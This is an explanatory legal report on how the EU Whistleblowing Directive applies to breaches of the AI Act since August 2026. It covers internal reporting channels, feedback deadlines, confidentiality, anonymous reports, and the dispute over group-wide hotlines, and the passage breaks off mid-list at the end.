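# Internal whistleblowing channels under EU law and their extension to breaches of the AI Act

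## How EU whistleblowing law and the AI Act fit together

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing by someone who came across it through work. The main EU law on the subject, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) (the Directive), requires most employers with 50 or more workers to run an internal channel through which staff can report breaches of EU law, and it bans anyone from punishing a worker for making such a report. Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (the AI Act) governs artificial intelligence in the EU and puts duties on, among others, the companies that develop large general-purpose models. A single sentence in Article 87 of the AI Act connects the two laws. In the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy, *Article 87*, it reads that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation". Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026.

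An employee who suspects an AI company of breaking the AI Act can therefore now report it with the Directive's protection. The strength of that protection depends partly on the country, because the AI Act is a regulation that applies directly, while the Directive takes effect through national laws.

### A directive and a regulation

An EU directive requires member states to achieve a result, and each state passes its own national law to do so, a step called transposition. A regulation applies directly to companies and people, in the same terms in every member state, without needing a national law.

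The Directive is addressed to the member states under Article 29, so Article 8 requires them to ensure that companies set up reporting channels. Companies' duties come from national statutes, such as the Irish one for a company in Dublin or the German one for a company in Munich. The EU's Court of Justice has long held that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private company, so where a national statute falls short of the Directive, a worker usually cannot rely on the Directive against the employer.

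Some of the variation between countries is deliberate, because the Directive sets minimum standards. Article 25 lets a state protect reporting persons more generously, and Article 6 leaves each state to decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports. The rest of the variation comes from late or incorrect transposition. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reviewed the national laws in 2024. Its *Protection for whistleblowers* reports that every state had transposed the main provisions, generally very late, and that the national laws still needed improvement on which breaches they cover, the conditions for protection and the measures against retaliation.

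The AI Act is a regulation, so its duties apply directly to companies. EU regulations end with the standard formula "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", which also appears in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus.

Whether a company has broken the AI Act is a question of EU law, so the answer should in principle be the same across the Union. But what happens to an employee who reports the breach depends largely on which of the 27 member states' laws applies. National law determines who inside the company must reply, which national authority takes the complaint and what compensation a court can order after a dismissal.

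### Three ways to report

Besides a company's own staff, Article 4 of the Directive covers self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, volunteers, people who work for suppliers, former workers, and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. Under Article 5, they may report reasonable suspicions without proof, including suspicions about breaches that have not happened yet but very likely will. A breach can also be conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose.

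A whistleblower has three routes. The first is internal reporting to the employer, which must acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The second is external reporting to an authority the state has designated. The authority must also normally acknowledge the report within seven days, and it must give feedback within three months, or six in duly justified cases.

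A person can choose freely between internal and external reporting. Article 10 allows them to report externally after trying the internal channel or "by directly reporting through external reporting channels". Under Article 7, states are to encourage internal reporting first, without requiring it, where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation. A company may recommend its own channel to staff, but it cannot make protection conditional on using it first, since Article 24 rules out any agreement or policy that limits the Directive's rights.

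The authorities in this scheme are national, but the regulator for general-purpose AI models is European. Under Article 6(4), people who report a breach within the Directive's scope to an EU institution or office get protection on the same conditions as those who report externally. In a 2025 explainer for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, Koivula and Koch still expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which could pass the case on to the EU regulator. They expected this because they were unsure how states would fit the AI Act into their whistleblowing laws.

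The third route, public disclosure, means making information public, for instance through the press. Article 15 protects it only in certain situations. One is that the person has already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and no appropriate action followed in time. Under this condition, someone whose company ignored an internal report must still have reported to an authority. Koivula and Koch describe the condition more loosely than the article does, as open to anyone who has reported "internally or externally".

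A person may also go public straight away if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. The same applies if they reasonably believe that an external report would carry a risk of retaliation or be unlikely to succeed, for example because the authority may be colluding with the wrongdoer. Public disclosure is the riskiest of the three routes because the worker makes these judgements alone and a court reviews them later.

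### Protection from retaliation

To be protected under Article 6, a person must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and fell within the Directive's scope, and must have used one of the three routes. A person who meets these conditions keeps the protection even if the information turns out to be wrong, but anyone who knowingly reports false information is not protected and faces penalties under Article 23.

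Article 19 requires states to prohibit retaliation in any form, including threats and attempts. Its fifteen examples include dismissal, demotion, a bad reference, failure to renew a temporary contract, an industry blacklist and referral to a psychiatrist.

Article 21(5) reverses the burden of proof in retaliation cases. Without this rule the ban on retaliation would be weak, because the employer holds the evidence of its motive. Suppose an engineer reports in March that a company skipped a legally required safety test, and the company dismisses the engineer in June. The engineer has to prove only the report and the dismissal. The court must then presume that the dismissal was retaliation for the report, unless the company proves that it had duly justified grounds, such as a redundancy plan that it drew up in January and applied to the whole team. The company loses if its evidence leaves the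 matter in doubt.

Article 87 matters in practice to people at AI companies because the presumption helps only those whose reports the Directive covers. Until August 2026, an engineer whose concern fell under the AI Act and no other EU law could not count on the presumption. Koivula and Koch point out that some concerns about AI already qualified under older headings such as product safety, consumer protection or data protection, but the worker had to identify which one applied.

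Confidentiality agreements are a related obstacle in an industry that guards its methods closely. Under Article 21, a person who reports in accordance with the Directive does not violate any restriction on disclosure, provided they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The same applies to trade secrets. But national criminal law still applies if obtaining the information was a crime in its own right, such as breaking into a computer system.

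### Model providers and their duties

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Under the rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The provider is the company, wherever it is based, that develops the model or has it developed and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company that adapts someone else's model also becomes a provider if the adaptation takes more than a third of the original training computation, which is rare. These are the Commission's working interpretations, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

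The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the provision as it stood after the July 2026 amendment, contains the duties of every provider:

- to keep technical documentation of the model, including how the company trained and tested it, and hand it to the regulator on request;
- to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
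- to publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower threshold, and the Commission can designate others. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will.

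*Article 55*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of the law, lists further duties for providers of these models. The provider must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. A provider can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 or by other means that the Commission finds adequate.

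### The AI Office and its need for insiders

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. The Commission has exclusive competence to enforce these rules, so no national regulator can open its own case against a provider under Article 53 or 55. National authorities do enforce the duty to run an internal reporting channel, because that duty comes from national whistleblowing statutes.

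Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, require access to a model to test it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogue with the provider the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

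Most of what the AI Office learns comes from the company it supervises. The provider writes the technical documentation, runs the evaluations and initially decides whether an incident was serious. Only one of the four duties in Article 53, the training summary, requires publication. An official can judge the tests in a safety evaluation but will have trouble noticing one that the company ran and left out, whereas the people who ran it know about it. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity, a breach of Article 55 that an outsider might discover only after a theft. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives the same reason for the office's own reporting channel, which is that insiders can reveal violations that "might otherwise go undetected", and can do so early.

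Early reporting matters because Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use, and during development hardly anyone outside the company has seen the model. However, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Koivula and Koch therefore thought it unclear whether a worker would be protected when reporting a risk that arises only from a company's internal use of its own model. The Commission's guidelines reduce this doubt somewhat, since they count internal use as placing the model on the market when that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the Union.

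Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that tips help regulators. Koivula and Koch cite the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has led to more than $6.3 billion in monetary sanctions since 2010. But that programme pays informants a share of the money and the Directive offers no reward, so the figure is a poor guide to what the AI Office can expect. The AI Office's small size is a better reason to think tips would help it. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, 40 of its staff worked on AI safety in the months before its new powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. An office that small cannot go through every provider's records, so it has to know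 what to ask for, and a worker's report can provide that information.

### How the rules arrived

These rules took effect at different times. Model providers had duties for a year before the Commission could investigate or fine them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Office began taking whistleblower reports about eight months before the Directive extended to the AI Act. The Commission warned that protection from retaliation would not cover such reports until August 2026 (Law Society of Ireland, 2025, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*). The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the dates for model providers or for Article 87.

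- **23 October 2019:** The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the Directive.
- **17 December 2021:** The deadline for transposition passed. States had two more years to extend the channel duty to companies with 50 to 249 workers.
- **13 June 2024:** Parliament and Council signed the AI Act, a date given by European Sources Online. It entered into force on 1 August.
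- **2 August 2025:** The duties in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply. Models already on the market before that day have until 2 August 2027 to comply.
- **24 November 2025:** The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool, as Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025) reported that day.
- **2 August 2026:** Article 87 and the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers took effect.

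## Articles 8 and 9 of the Directive: what an internal channel must do

Article 8 of the Directive determines which organisations need an internal channel and who may run it, and Article 9 sets out how the channel must work. Companies owe these duties under national statutes, which must meet at least the standard set by the two articles. The Directive's preamble has 110 recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the reasons for the law. Recitals create no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles, and several recitals on internal channels go further than the article they explain.

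### Which companies need a channel

A private company needs a channel if it has 50 or more workers. Article 8(3) applies this test to each "legal entity", normally each registered company. The Commission and some governments disagree about how the test applies within a corporate group.

The Directive contains no method for counting workers. Its recitals describe a worker as someone who performs services for pay under another person's direction, including part-time, fixed-term and agency staff. This description determines who is protected, but not the date on which a company must count its staff or whether two half-time employees count as one worker or two. Companies have to look for those answers in national law, which matters to a start-up whose headcount is around 50.

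Article 8(4) removes the 50-worker threshold for businesses that other EU laws already oblige to have a channel, mainly in financial services. Under Article 8(7), a member state may also require other companies with fewer than 50 workers to have one. The state must first assess the risk that their activities pose, "in particular" to the environment and public health, and then give the Commission its reasons. This wording leaves room for other risks, so a state could probably use the power for small AI developers. People at a company without a channel can report to an authority, with the same protection from retaliation.

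A company must open its channel to its own workers. Article 8(2) lets it choose whether to admit contractors, shareholders, suppliers' staff and former employees. A freelance tester who learns that a provider hid a dangerous result may therefore have no internal channel to use, although the Directive protects the tester like any employee. The recitals encourage companies to accept reports from agents and suppliers as far as possible. Where national law provides for it, the company must consult the social partners, such as trade unions, and get their agreement before it sets up the channel.

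### Why the threshold is 50 workers

The threshold was originally meant to spare small companies an administrative burden. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), which accompanied the proposal for the Directive, estimated that a channel would cost a medium-sized company €1,374 to set up and about €1,055 a year to run. The Commission put the yearly cost at less than 0.01 percent of such a company's average turnover. It is also only about 0.02 percent of average value added, which the Commission put at €5.57 million.

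If a channel is that cheap, cost alone is a weak reason to exempt anyone. The Commission also argued that it makes more sense for workers in a small company to go directly to an authority. That is plausible for a company of twelve people, where whoever receives the report may well be the person accused in it.

Under the 2018 proposal, a company with fewer than 50 workers would still have needed an internal channel if its annual turnover or balance sheet exceeded €10 million, because the Commission regarded such a company as medium-sized in practice.

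Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states settled the last open points on 11 March 2019. Three days later, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) presented the compromise to the national governments' representatives for approval. The compromise required every company with 50 or more employees to have an internal channel. For companies with fewer than 250 employees, states would have four years from the Directive's entry into force to impose this duty, and those companies could share resources for receiving and investigating reports. According to the European Commission, the Directive entered into force on 16 December 2019, so the later deadline for smaller companies fell in December 2023.

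The adopted Directive dropped the 2018 proposal's turnover test. This matters more for AI than for most industries, because a small team with enough money can train a large model. Headcount is a reasonable measure of how easily a company can afford a channel, but it doesn't measure well how much harm the company's products could do. Under the proposal, an AI start-up with 30 employees and €50 million of investors' money on its balance sheet would have needed a channel. Under the Directive, it doesn't need one unless its member state extends the duty, even if its model carries systemic risk.

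### Who may run the channel, and how people reach it

A company may run the channel itself or have a third party run it. The recitals list platform operators, outside lawyers, auditors and trade union or employee representatives as possible third parties. These third parties must offer guarantees of independence, confidentiality, data protection and secrecy, and Article 8(5) extends the safeguards of Article 9 to them. An outside law firm may depend on the company for other work, so its independence needs checking in each case.

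Companies with 50 to 249 workers may share staff and systems for receiving and investigating reports. Each company remains responsible for maintaining confidentiality, giving feedback and dealing with the reported breach.

Article 9(1)(a) requires a channel, whoever runs it, to protect the identity of the reporting person and of anyone else mentioned in the report, and to keep out unauthorised staff. An ordinary shared mailbox would fail this test if the reporting person's manager could open it, as would a ticketing system in which every administrator can read every ticket. The Directive does not prescribe any technology, and its recitals allow reports by post, physical complaint box, online platform or telephone hotline, provided identities stay confidential.

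Under Article 9(2), a company may accept written reports, oral reports or both, while an authority's external channel must accept both. Oral reporting must be possible by telephone or another voice messaging system and, if the person asks, in a physical meeting within a reasonable time. It is not entirely clear whether a company that accepts only written reports must also grant a meeting. The article lists the meeting as a form of oral reporting, which such a company does not offer, but the recital applies the right to a meeting to internal channels in general. A company can avoid the dispute by granting a meeting on request.

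Article 9(1)(g) also requires the company to provide clear and easily accessible information about reporting to national authorities and, "where relevant", to EU institutions and offices. For a provider of general-purpose models, the AI Office is relevant because the Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on those models. An internal policy that describes only the company's own hotline therefore does not meet this requirement. The recitals suggest putting the information on the company's website, where contractors and suppliers can also find it, and covering it in ethics training.

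### An impartial person and diligent follow-up

Under Article 9(1)(c), the company must designate an impartial person or department to follow up on reports. The same person may receive the report, investigate it and reply. This person stays in contact with the reporting person and can ask for more information, although under the recitals the reporting person does not have to supply it.

The Directive does not define "impartial". The recitals refer to independence and the absence of conflicts of interest, and allow someone in a smaller company to handle reports alongside another job, such as head of compliance, human resources, finance or audit, legal or privacy officer, or board member. Any of these people could have a conflict in a particular case. A head of human resources may have signed the reporting person's warning letter, and a legal officer may have advised that the disputed conduct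 was lawful. A sensible procedure therefore provides a substitute for cases that involve the usual handler. At an AI company, the executive who approved a model's release should not assess a report that the model's safety evaluation was incomplete.

Follow-up must be "diligent", another word the Directive leaves undefined. Article 5 defines follow-up as any action to assess the accuracy of the allegations and, where relevant, to address the breach. An internal enquiry counts, and so does closing the case. The definition implies a minimum, because assessing whether an allegation is accurate requires looking at some evidence. If an engineer reports that the company left a failed test out of its documentation, the handler has to compare the test records with the documentation, or have someone competent do it. Asking the head of the team whether everything is in order would hardly be enough.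 Beyond that minimum, the Directive sets no standard for how many witnesses to interview or how senior the investigator should be, and a court would have to judge each case on its facts.

National laws have not made the standard much clearer. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024), the full report on its review of those laws, found that most states had transposed parts of Article 9 incorrectly, such as the rules on diligent follow-up and the time limits for acknowledgments and meetings. In April 2026 the Whistleblowing International Network's *EU Whistleblowing Monitor* (2026) still listed none of the 27 states as fully compliant and recorded no enforcement action by the Commission over the content of their laws.

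The Commission is now evaluating the Directive and could use the evaluation to propose clearer wording. Nowers and Terracol (2026), in *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, see a revision as a risk and warn that the outcome is far from guaranteed. The evaluation was still under way in late November. Experts from the member states met in Brussels to discuss the preliminary findings of a study for it, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, a notice from Slovenia's anti-corruption commission (Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije).

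### What counts as feedback

The Directive requires feedback because many people who think reporting is pointless keep quiet. The European Commission argued in 2018 that recipients of reports had to follow up and reply within a set time to reassure potential whistleblowers that the system worked. The recitals add that a person who knows what is happening is less likely to make further reports or go public unnecessarily, a reason that appeals more to employers.

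The Directive's consolidated text defines feedback as telling the reporting person which steps the recipient has taken or "envisaged" in response to the report, and why. Because planned steps count, a company can meet the deadline before it has finished, or even started, its investigation. For example, the company could tell the engineer that it has opened an enquiry because the test logs appear to contradict the documentation, and that it expects to finish in February. This message is feedback because it gives an action and a reason, whereas a statement that the company takes all concerns seriously gives neither.

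The recitals go further, providing that the reporting person should "in all cases" learn of the investigation's progress and outcome. If, after three months, the company has not yet decided what to do, it should tell the person so and explain what further feedback to expect. But Article 9 does not require the company to report the outcome, whereas Article 11 requires authorities to communicate the final result of investigations under procedures in national law. A company that gives proper interim feedback in month three and nothing afterwards has therefore kept to the wording of Article 9, though hardly to its purpose. The engineer could argue that the duty to maintain communication continues until the case closes, and the recital would support this.

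The recitals also allow a company to leave out of its feedback any information that would prejudice the enquiry or affect the rights of the person under suspicion. For instance, a company can usually tell the engineer that it has corrected the documentation without revealing which colleague it disciplined.

### Counting the days

The company must acknowledge a report within seven calendar days of receiving it. It must give feedback within three months of the acknowledgment or, if it sends none, within three months of the end of the seven-day period.

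Suppose the engineer's report arrives on Monday 7 September 2026. The acknowledgment is due by Monday 14 September. The latest date for feedback depends on what the company does in that first week:

| Acknowledgment | Latest date for feedback |
|---|---|
| 7 September, the day of receipt | 7 December 2026 |
| 10 September | 10 December 2026 |
| 14 September, the last permitted day | 14 December 2026 |
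| None | 14 December 2026 |

A company that breaches its duty by never acknowledging the report thus gets four days longer to give feedback than one that acknowledges it on 10 September, and a week longer than one that does so at once. The advantage is small, and the rule does stop a company from postponing the feedback deadline forever by staying silent.

A late acknowledgment produces an odder result. If the company acknowledges the report on 1 October, it literally has three months from that day, until 1 January 2027, to give feedback. That is 18 days longer than if it had never acknowledged the report. A court would probably reject a reading that rewards lateness and hold the company to 14 December, but Article 9 does not expressly address this case.

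Article 9 requires feedback within a "reasonable timeframe" of no more than three months. If the handler can check a simple allegation in an afternoon, taking the full three months to reply is hard to call reasonable. In practice, however, a worker would struggle to prove that the company should have replied sooner, so companies are effectively held only to the three-month limit.

Article 9 requires companies to acknowledge every internal report. An authority that receives an external report may skip the acknowledgment if the person reporting asks it to, or if a reply would put that person's identity at risk. Article 9 does not prescribe what an acknowledgment must contain, so an automatic message confirming that the report has arrived is probably enough.

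### What a missed deadline opens up

In its 2018 plan, the European Commission wanted workers to report to their employer first and go to an authority only if the internal channel did not work or could not reasonably be expected to. Business associations had argued strongly for this order, but the 2019 compromise dropped it. The Council of the European Union explained that states would encourage internal reporting, but whistleblowers who went directly to an authority would keep their protection.

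As a result, a missed deadline adds little to the right to report externally. The engineer could have gone to an authority on 7 September without waiting for the company to miss its deadline. The deadline may matter more in member states that transposed this right incorrectly. The European Commission found in 2024 that several still required workers to report internally first, or allowed direct external reports only in specific circumstances. In those states, proof that the employer ignored a report may help the worker satisfy the national rule.

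Article 15(1)(a) protects a public disclosure only if the person has first made an external report. An engineer who has reported only to the company and heard nothing by 14 December therefore cannot rely on that ground to go to the press, however long the company stays silent.

If the engineer waits for the company's deadline to pass and reports to an authority on 15 December, the authority then has its own period for giving feedback. Article 11 does not specify when that period begins. Counted from the report, it ends on 15 March 2027, or on 15 June if the authority can justify the longer period. The engineer who wants to rely on Article 15(1)(a) may therefore have to wait more than nine months from the first report. Reporting to the company and the authority on the same day would shorten the wait, because both periods would run together. The authority's would end on 7 December 2026, or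 on 7 March 2027 with the extension.

Article 15 is also unclear when someone reports to the company and the authority in parallel, because it refers to the company's time limit "or" the authority's. If the company's limit has expired but the authority's has not, someone could read the article as already allowing public disclosure. The recital supports the opposite reading, since it describes a breach that remains unaddressed despite both internal and external reporting, so waiting for the authority is safer.

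Article 15(1)(a) also requires a lack of appropriate action, which late feedback does not establish by itself. A company that corrected the documentation in October but neglected to tell the engineer would have broken its duty to give feedback, but it would have dealt with the breach. Conversely, a company may reply on time with a plan that nobody carries out. Under the recitals, the appropriateness of follow-up should be judged by objective criteria, and an authority may sometimes act appropriately by closing a case as clearly minor. An engineer who merely disagrees with the result therefore takes a risk by going public.

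Article 15(1)(b) sets out grounds for going public straight away, and none of them depends on a deadline. One is that the authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach effectively if it received an external report. An employer's silence is weak evidence of this because it shows little about how the authority would respond. An engineer who also has reason to think that someone is destroying test logs has a stronger case, since the article mentions the concealment or destruction of evidence. Article 15(2) also leaves in place the rules some countries have to protect people who speak to the press.

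The consequences for a company that misses a deadline depend on national law, because Article 23 requires penalties for hindering a report, retaliation, vexatious lawsuits and breaches of confidentiality, but not for lateness.

### Anonymous reports

The handler of a confidential report knows who made it but keeps the name secret, whereas an anonymous report is one whose author is unknown even to the handler. The Directive requires confidentiality in every member state but lets each state decide how to treat anonymous reports, so Article 9(1)(e) requires diligent follow-up of them only where national law provides for it.

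The European Commission found in 2024 that about half of the national laws regulate anonymous reporting. Most of these oblige at least the authorities, and in some cases every organisation with a channel, to accept anonymous reports. A few then relax the duties to acknowledge such reports, follow up on them or give feedback. The Commission objects to this because, in its view, a state that requires companies to accept anonymous reports must give anonymous whistleblowers the same procedural rights as everyone else.

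Those rights are of practical use only if the company can reply. It cannot acknowledge a letter without a return address or update the sender, whereas an online platform can let the person log in with a case number and exchange messages without giving a name. If the company later works out that an engineer made an anonymous report and retaliates, Article 6(3) still gives the engineer the Directive's protection on the usual conditions. However, in a state without a duty to accept anonymous reports, the engineer may have no right to have the company look into the matter.

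### Keeping the reporting person's identity secret

Article 16 prohibits revealing the reporting person's identity to anyone beyond the staff authorised to receive or follow up on reports, unless the person explicitly consents. A chief executive who is not among the authorised staff has no right to the name. The rule also covers any information from which someone could deduce the identity, directly or indirectly.

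This is difficult to respect in a specialised team. Suppose only four people knew about the failed safety test. If the investigator asks their manager about that test, the manager can narrow the source down to four people without hearing a name. Asking for all the team's test records from the past six months would reveal much less. Sometimes any useful enquiry would expose the person, and the handler then has to ask for their consent or find another way to check the facts.

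The only exception to confidentiality is a necessary and proportionate legal obligation to disclose the reporting person's identity in an investigation by national authorities or in court proceedings, for example to protect the rights of the accused. The reporting person must be told before the disclosure unless this would jeopardise the investigation or the proceedings. A company's wish to know who reported it does not justify disclosure. National laws are uneven here too, and the European Commission found that several states had failed to limit the exception to investigations and court proceedings.

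### Records

Under Article 18, companies must keep a record of every report they receive, but for no longer than is necessary and proportionate. The Directive does not set a fixed period. Under Article 17, companies may not collect personal data that are manifestly irrelevant to a report and must delete any they collect by accident.

The rules for documenting an oral report depend on how the person made it. If the company uses a recorded telephone line, it may keep the recording or a complete transcript, provided the person consents. After a call on an unrecorded line, it may write accurate minutes. If the person reports in a meeting, the company must keep a complete and accurate record, again with the person's consent, either as a recording or as minutes. It must let the person check, correct and sign any transcript or minutes. The signature matters if the case reaches court and the parties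 disagree about what the engineer reported in September.

Under the recitals, every report should be retrievable, and authorities should be able to use the information as evidence where appropriate. The records could also show whether a company met its deadlines, but Article 18 expressly covers only the reports, not the acknowledgment or the feedback. A careful company will log the dates of both, since it may otherwise be unable to prove that it replied on time.

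The Directive produces no public count of internal reports, because the annual statistics that member states send to the Commission under Article 27 cover only reports to authorities. Some states collect more data. According to Slovenia's anti-corruption commission, the Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije, organisations that must have an internal channel have to send it data on the previous year's reports by 1 March.

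### Contracts cannot remove these rights

Article 24 requires states to ensure that no agreement, policy, form or condition of employment can waive or limit the Directive's rights and remedies. The ban expressly covers arbitration agreements signed before a dispute arises, which would otherwise let an employer keep a retaliation claim out of the public courts.

The ban also covers clauses that restrict reporting indirectly. A severance agreement that required a departing engineer to repay the money after contacting the AI Office would penalise the engineer for using a right granted by the Directive. A policy that required staff to get the legal department's approval before reporting externally would limit their choice between internal and external reporting. Neither should have any effect against a report that meets the Directive's conditions. The recitals apply the same principle to loyalty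 clauses and non-disclosure agreements.

A confidentiality agreement still covers information that a whistleblower has no reasonable grounds to think necessary for revealing a breach. An engineer may hand over the test logs that reveal the breach, for example, but is not protected for disclosing the source code of an unrelated product. An employer can therefore lawfully remind staff of their duty of confidentiality, as long as it does not give the impression that the duty prevents them from reporting a breach.

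## The group-channel dispute: which company in a corporate group must have a channel

Large companies usually consist of several legal entities. An AI developer may have a parent company in California and subsidiaries in Dublin, Paris and Munich, each with its own staff. Multinational groups generally run one whistleblowing hotline for all staff and have a compliance department at headquarters handle the reports. But Article 8(3) of the Directive requires each legal entity with 50 or more workers to have a channel, and it makes no exception for groups. In 2021, while most member states were still drafting laws to implement the Directive, companies and the European Commission disagreed over whether a subsidiary could meet this requirement by sending its staff to the group's hotline.

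### What the Commission told the companies

Large companies from Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and elsewhere put the question to the Commission, according to *Is this the end of group wide whistleblower systems and central investigations* (2021), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance. The Commission's services answered in two statements, which another law firm, Oppenhoff (2021), dates to 2 and 29 June.

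In the letter of 29 June, the European Commission (2021) wrote that Article 8(3) "leaves no room for interpretation". It said that every legal entity with 50 or more workers needs its own channel, whether or not it belongs to a group, and that any other reading would be contrary to the law (*contra legem*). A group may keep its central hotline and encourage staff to use it, but only in addition to the local channels, and the worker chooses which to use.

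The letter does give groups some flexibility. Companies with 50 to 249 workers may share resources with other companies in the same group as well as with unrelated ones. A subsidiary of that size may also use its parent's investigators, on four conditions:

- the subsidiary keeps its own channel open;
- it tells reporting persons clearly that designated staff at headquarters may read the report in order to investigate it;
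- the reporting person can object and have only the subsidiary investigate;
- the subsidiary itself takes any other follow-up measures and gives the feedback.

Subsidiaries of any size have a further option when a report reveals a problem that is structural or affects several companies in the group, and the subsidiary has no power to solve it. The handler may ask for the reporting person's agreement to pass the facts to the company that can. A reporting person who refuses can withdraw the report and go to an authority instead.

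Article 8(5) lets a third party run the channel, but in November 2021 Commission officials told national experts that a company in the same group does not count as a third party. The European Commission's *Minutes of the sixth meeting of the Commission expert group* (2021) also record their view that a company may hire outsiders to receive reports, and in some cases to investigate them, but remains responsible for dealing with the breach. Subsidiaries may therefore centralise reporting by paying the same outside operator to run their hotlines, but not by giving the job to their parent's compliance department.

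None of this binds a court. The letter came from the acting head of a unit in the Commission's justice department, who acknowledged that the Court of Justice gives the authoritative interpretation.

### Local trust and central expertise

The wording of the Directive favours the Commission's position. Article 8(6) allows only companies with 50 to 249 workers to share resources, a limit that would make little sense if a company of any size could leave everything to its group. The law firm Morrison Foerster's defence of central hotlines, *European Commission Expert Group’s Requirement for Local Hotlines May Undermine Whistleblower Protection* (2021), argues that negotiators drafted Article 8(6) to meet a Belgian objection to the 50-worker threshold, and that the Directive is silent on sharing by larger companies. But the general rule applies to each legal entity, so that silence is a weak basis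 for an exception.

The practical argument for local channels is that people are more likely to report to someone they can find and trust. According to the European Commission, research before the 2018 proposal showed that potential whistleblowers did not know where or how to report, partly because they had no trusted local contact. A handler in Paris can meet a whistleblower there within days and will probably know which French authority is competent. A local duty also gives that authority a company within its jurisdiction to hold responsible. However, the research found a shortage of accessible channels, and this does not prove that a well-advertised central hotline would put people off.

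The companies replied that closeness is often the problem, because in a small subsidiary colleagues may quickly guess who made a report, and the local managers may be involved in the wrongdoing. Morrison Foerster added that a central team can send investigators with no ties to the local office and can decide when it is safe to let that office handle a case. Multinationals have run central hotlines since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law on corporate accountability. They often use outside operators that answer calls around the clock in many languages, so a caller could hardly tell a central hotline from a local one. Central hotlines also serve subsidiaries with fewer than 50 workers, and Morrison Foerster feared that some groups would close these hotlines if they had to pay for local channels as well.

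The European Commission answered that local channels must keep the reporting person's identity secret, and that a worker who distrusts local managers can turn to the parent company or an authority. The first point is weak, since a confidentiality rule doesn't stop colleagues from guessing who made the report. The second is stronger, because a worker with two channels can pick the one further from the people under suspicion, while a group-only system leaves headquarters as the only internal option. Cost is a minor objection, since the Commission expected a channel to cost little.

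At an AI developer, some of these arguments support the opposite side. If headquarters decides how to train, test and release a model, a report about those decisions probably concerns people at headquarters, and a hotline independent of the Dublin managers offers little protection. The argument from expertise becomes stronger, because a compliance officer in Dublin could keep an engineer's name secret but might be unable to judge whether a safety evaluation was adequate. A local handler with access to outside technical experts would suit such a case better than a purely local or purely central system.

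### States that allowed group channels anyway

Denmark's parliament adopted its whistleblowing law on 24 June 2021, according to the *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2026) by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body. This was about three weeks after the Commission's first statement. Ius Laboris' *Whistleblowing in Denmark* (2021) explains that groups could set up a joint scheme, "at least for the time being", instead of one for each company with more than 249 employees. According to Morrison Foerster, Danish legislators kept the option of repealing this rule if it proved incompatible with the position of the EU and the other member states. The firm reported that Sweden had also legislated for central hotlines.

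In July 2024 the Commission repeated its objection in a report to the European Parliament and the Council, *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937*. The report found that "a few" states had wrongly extended the flexibility of Article 8(6) to larger companies by letting groups set up a channel solely at group level. The Commission considers this contrary to the aim of keeping channels accessible and close to potential whistleblowers. The report does not name the states, so it is unclear whether Denmark and Sweden were among them.

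The European Commission has promised infringement proceedings "where necessary" to correct national laws. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have started any over group channels, and the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on them. Known cases concern other matters:

- On 6 March 2025 the Court ruled against five states for transposing the Directive late, as Renouveau & Démocratie's *Whistleblower protection*, a text by a union of EU staff, recounts.
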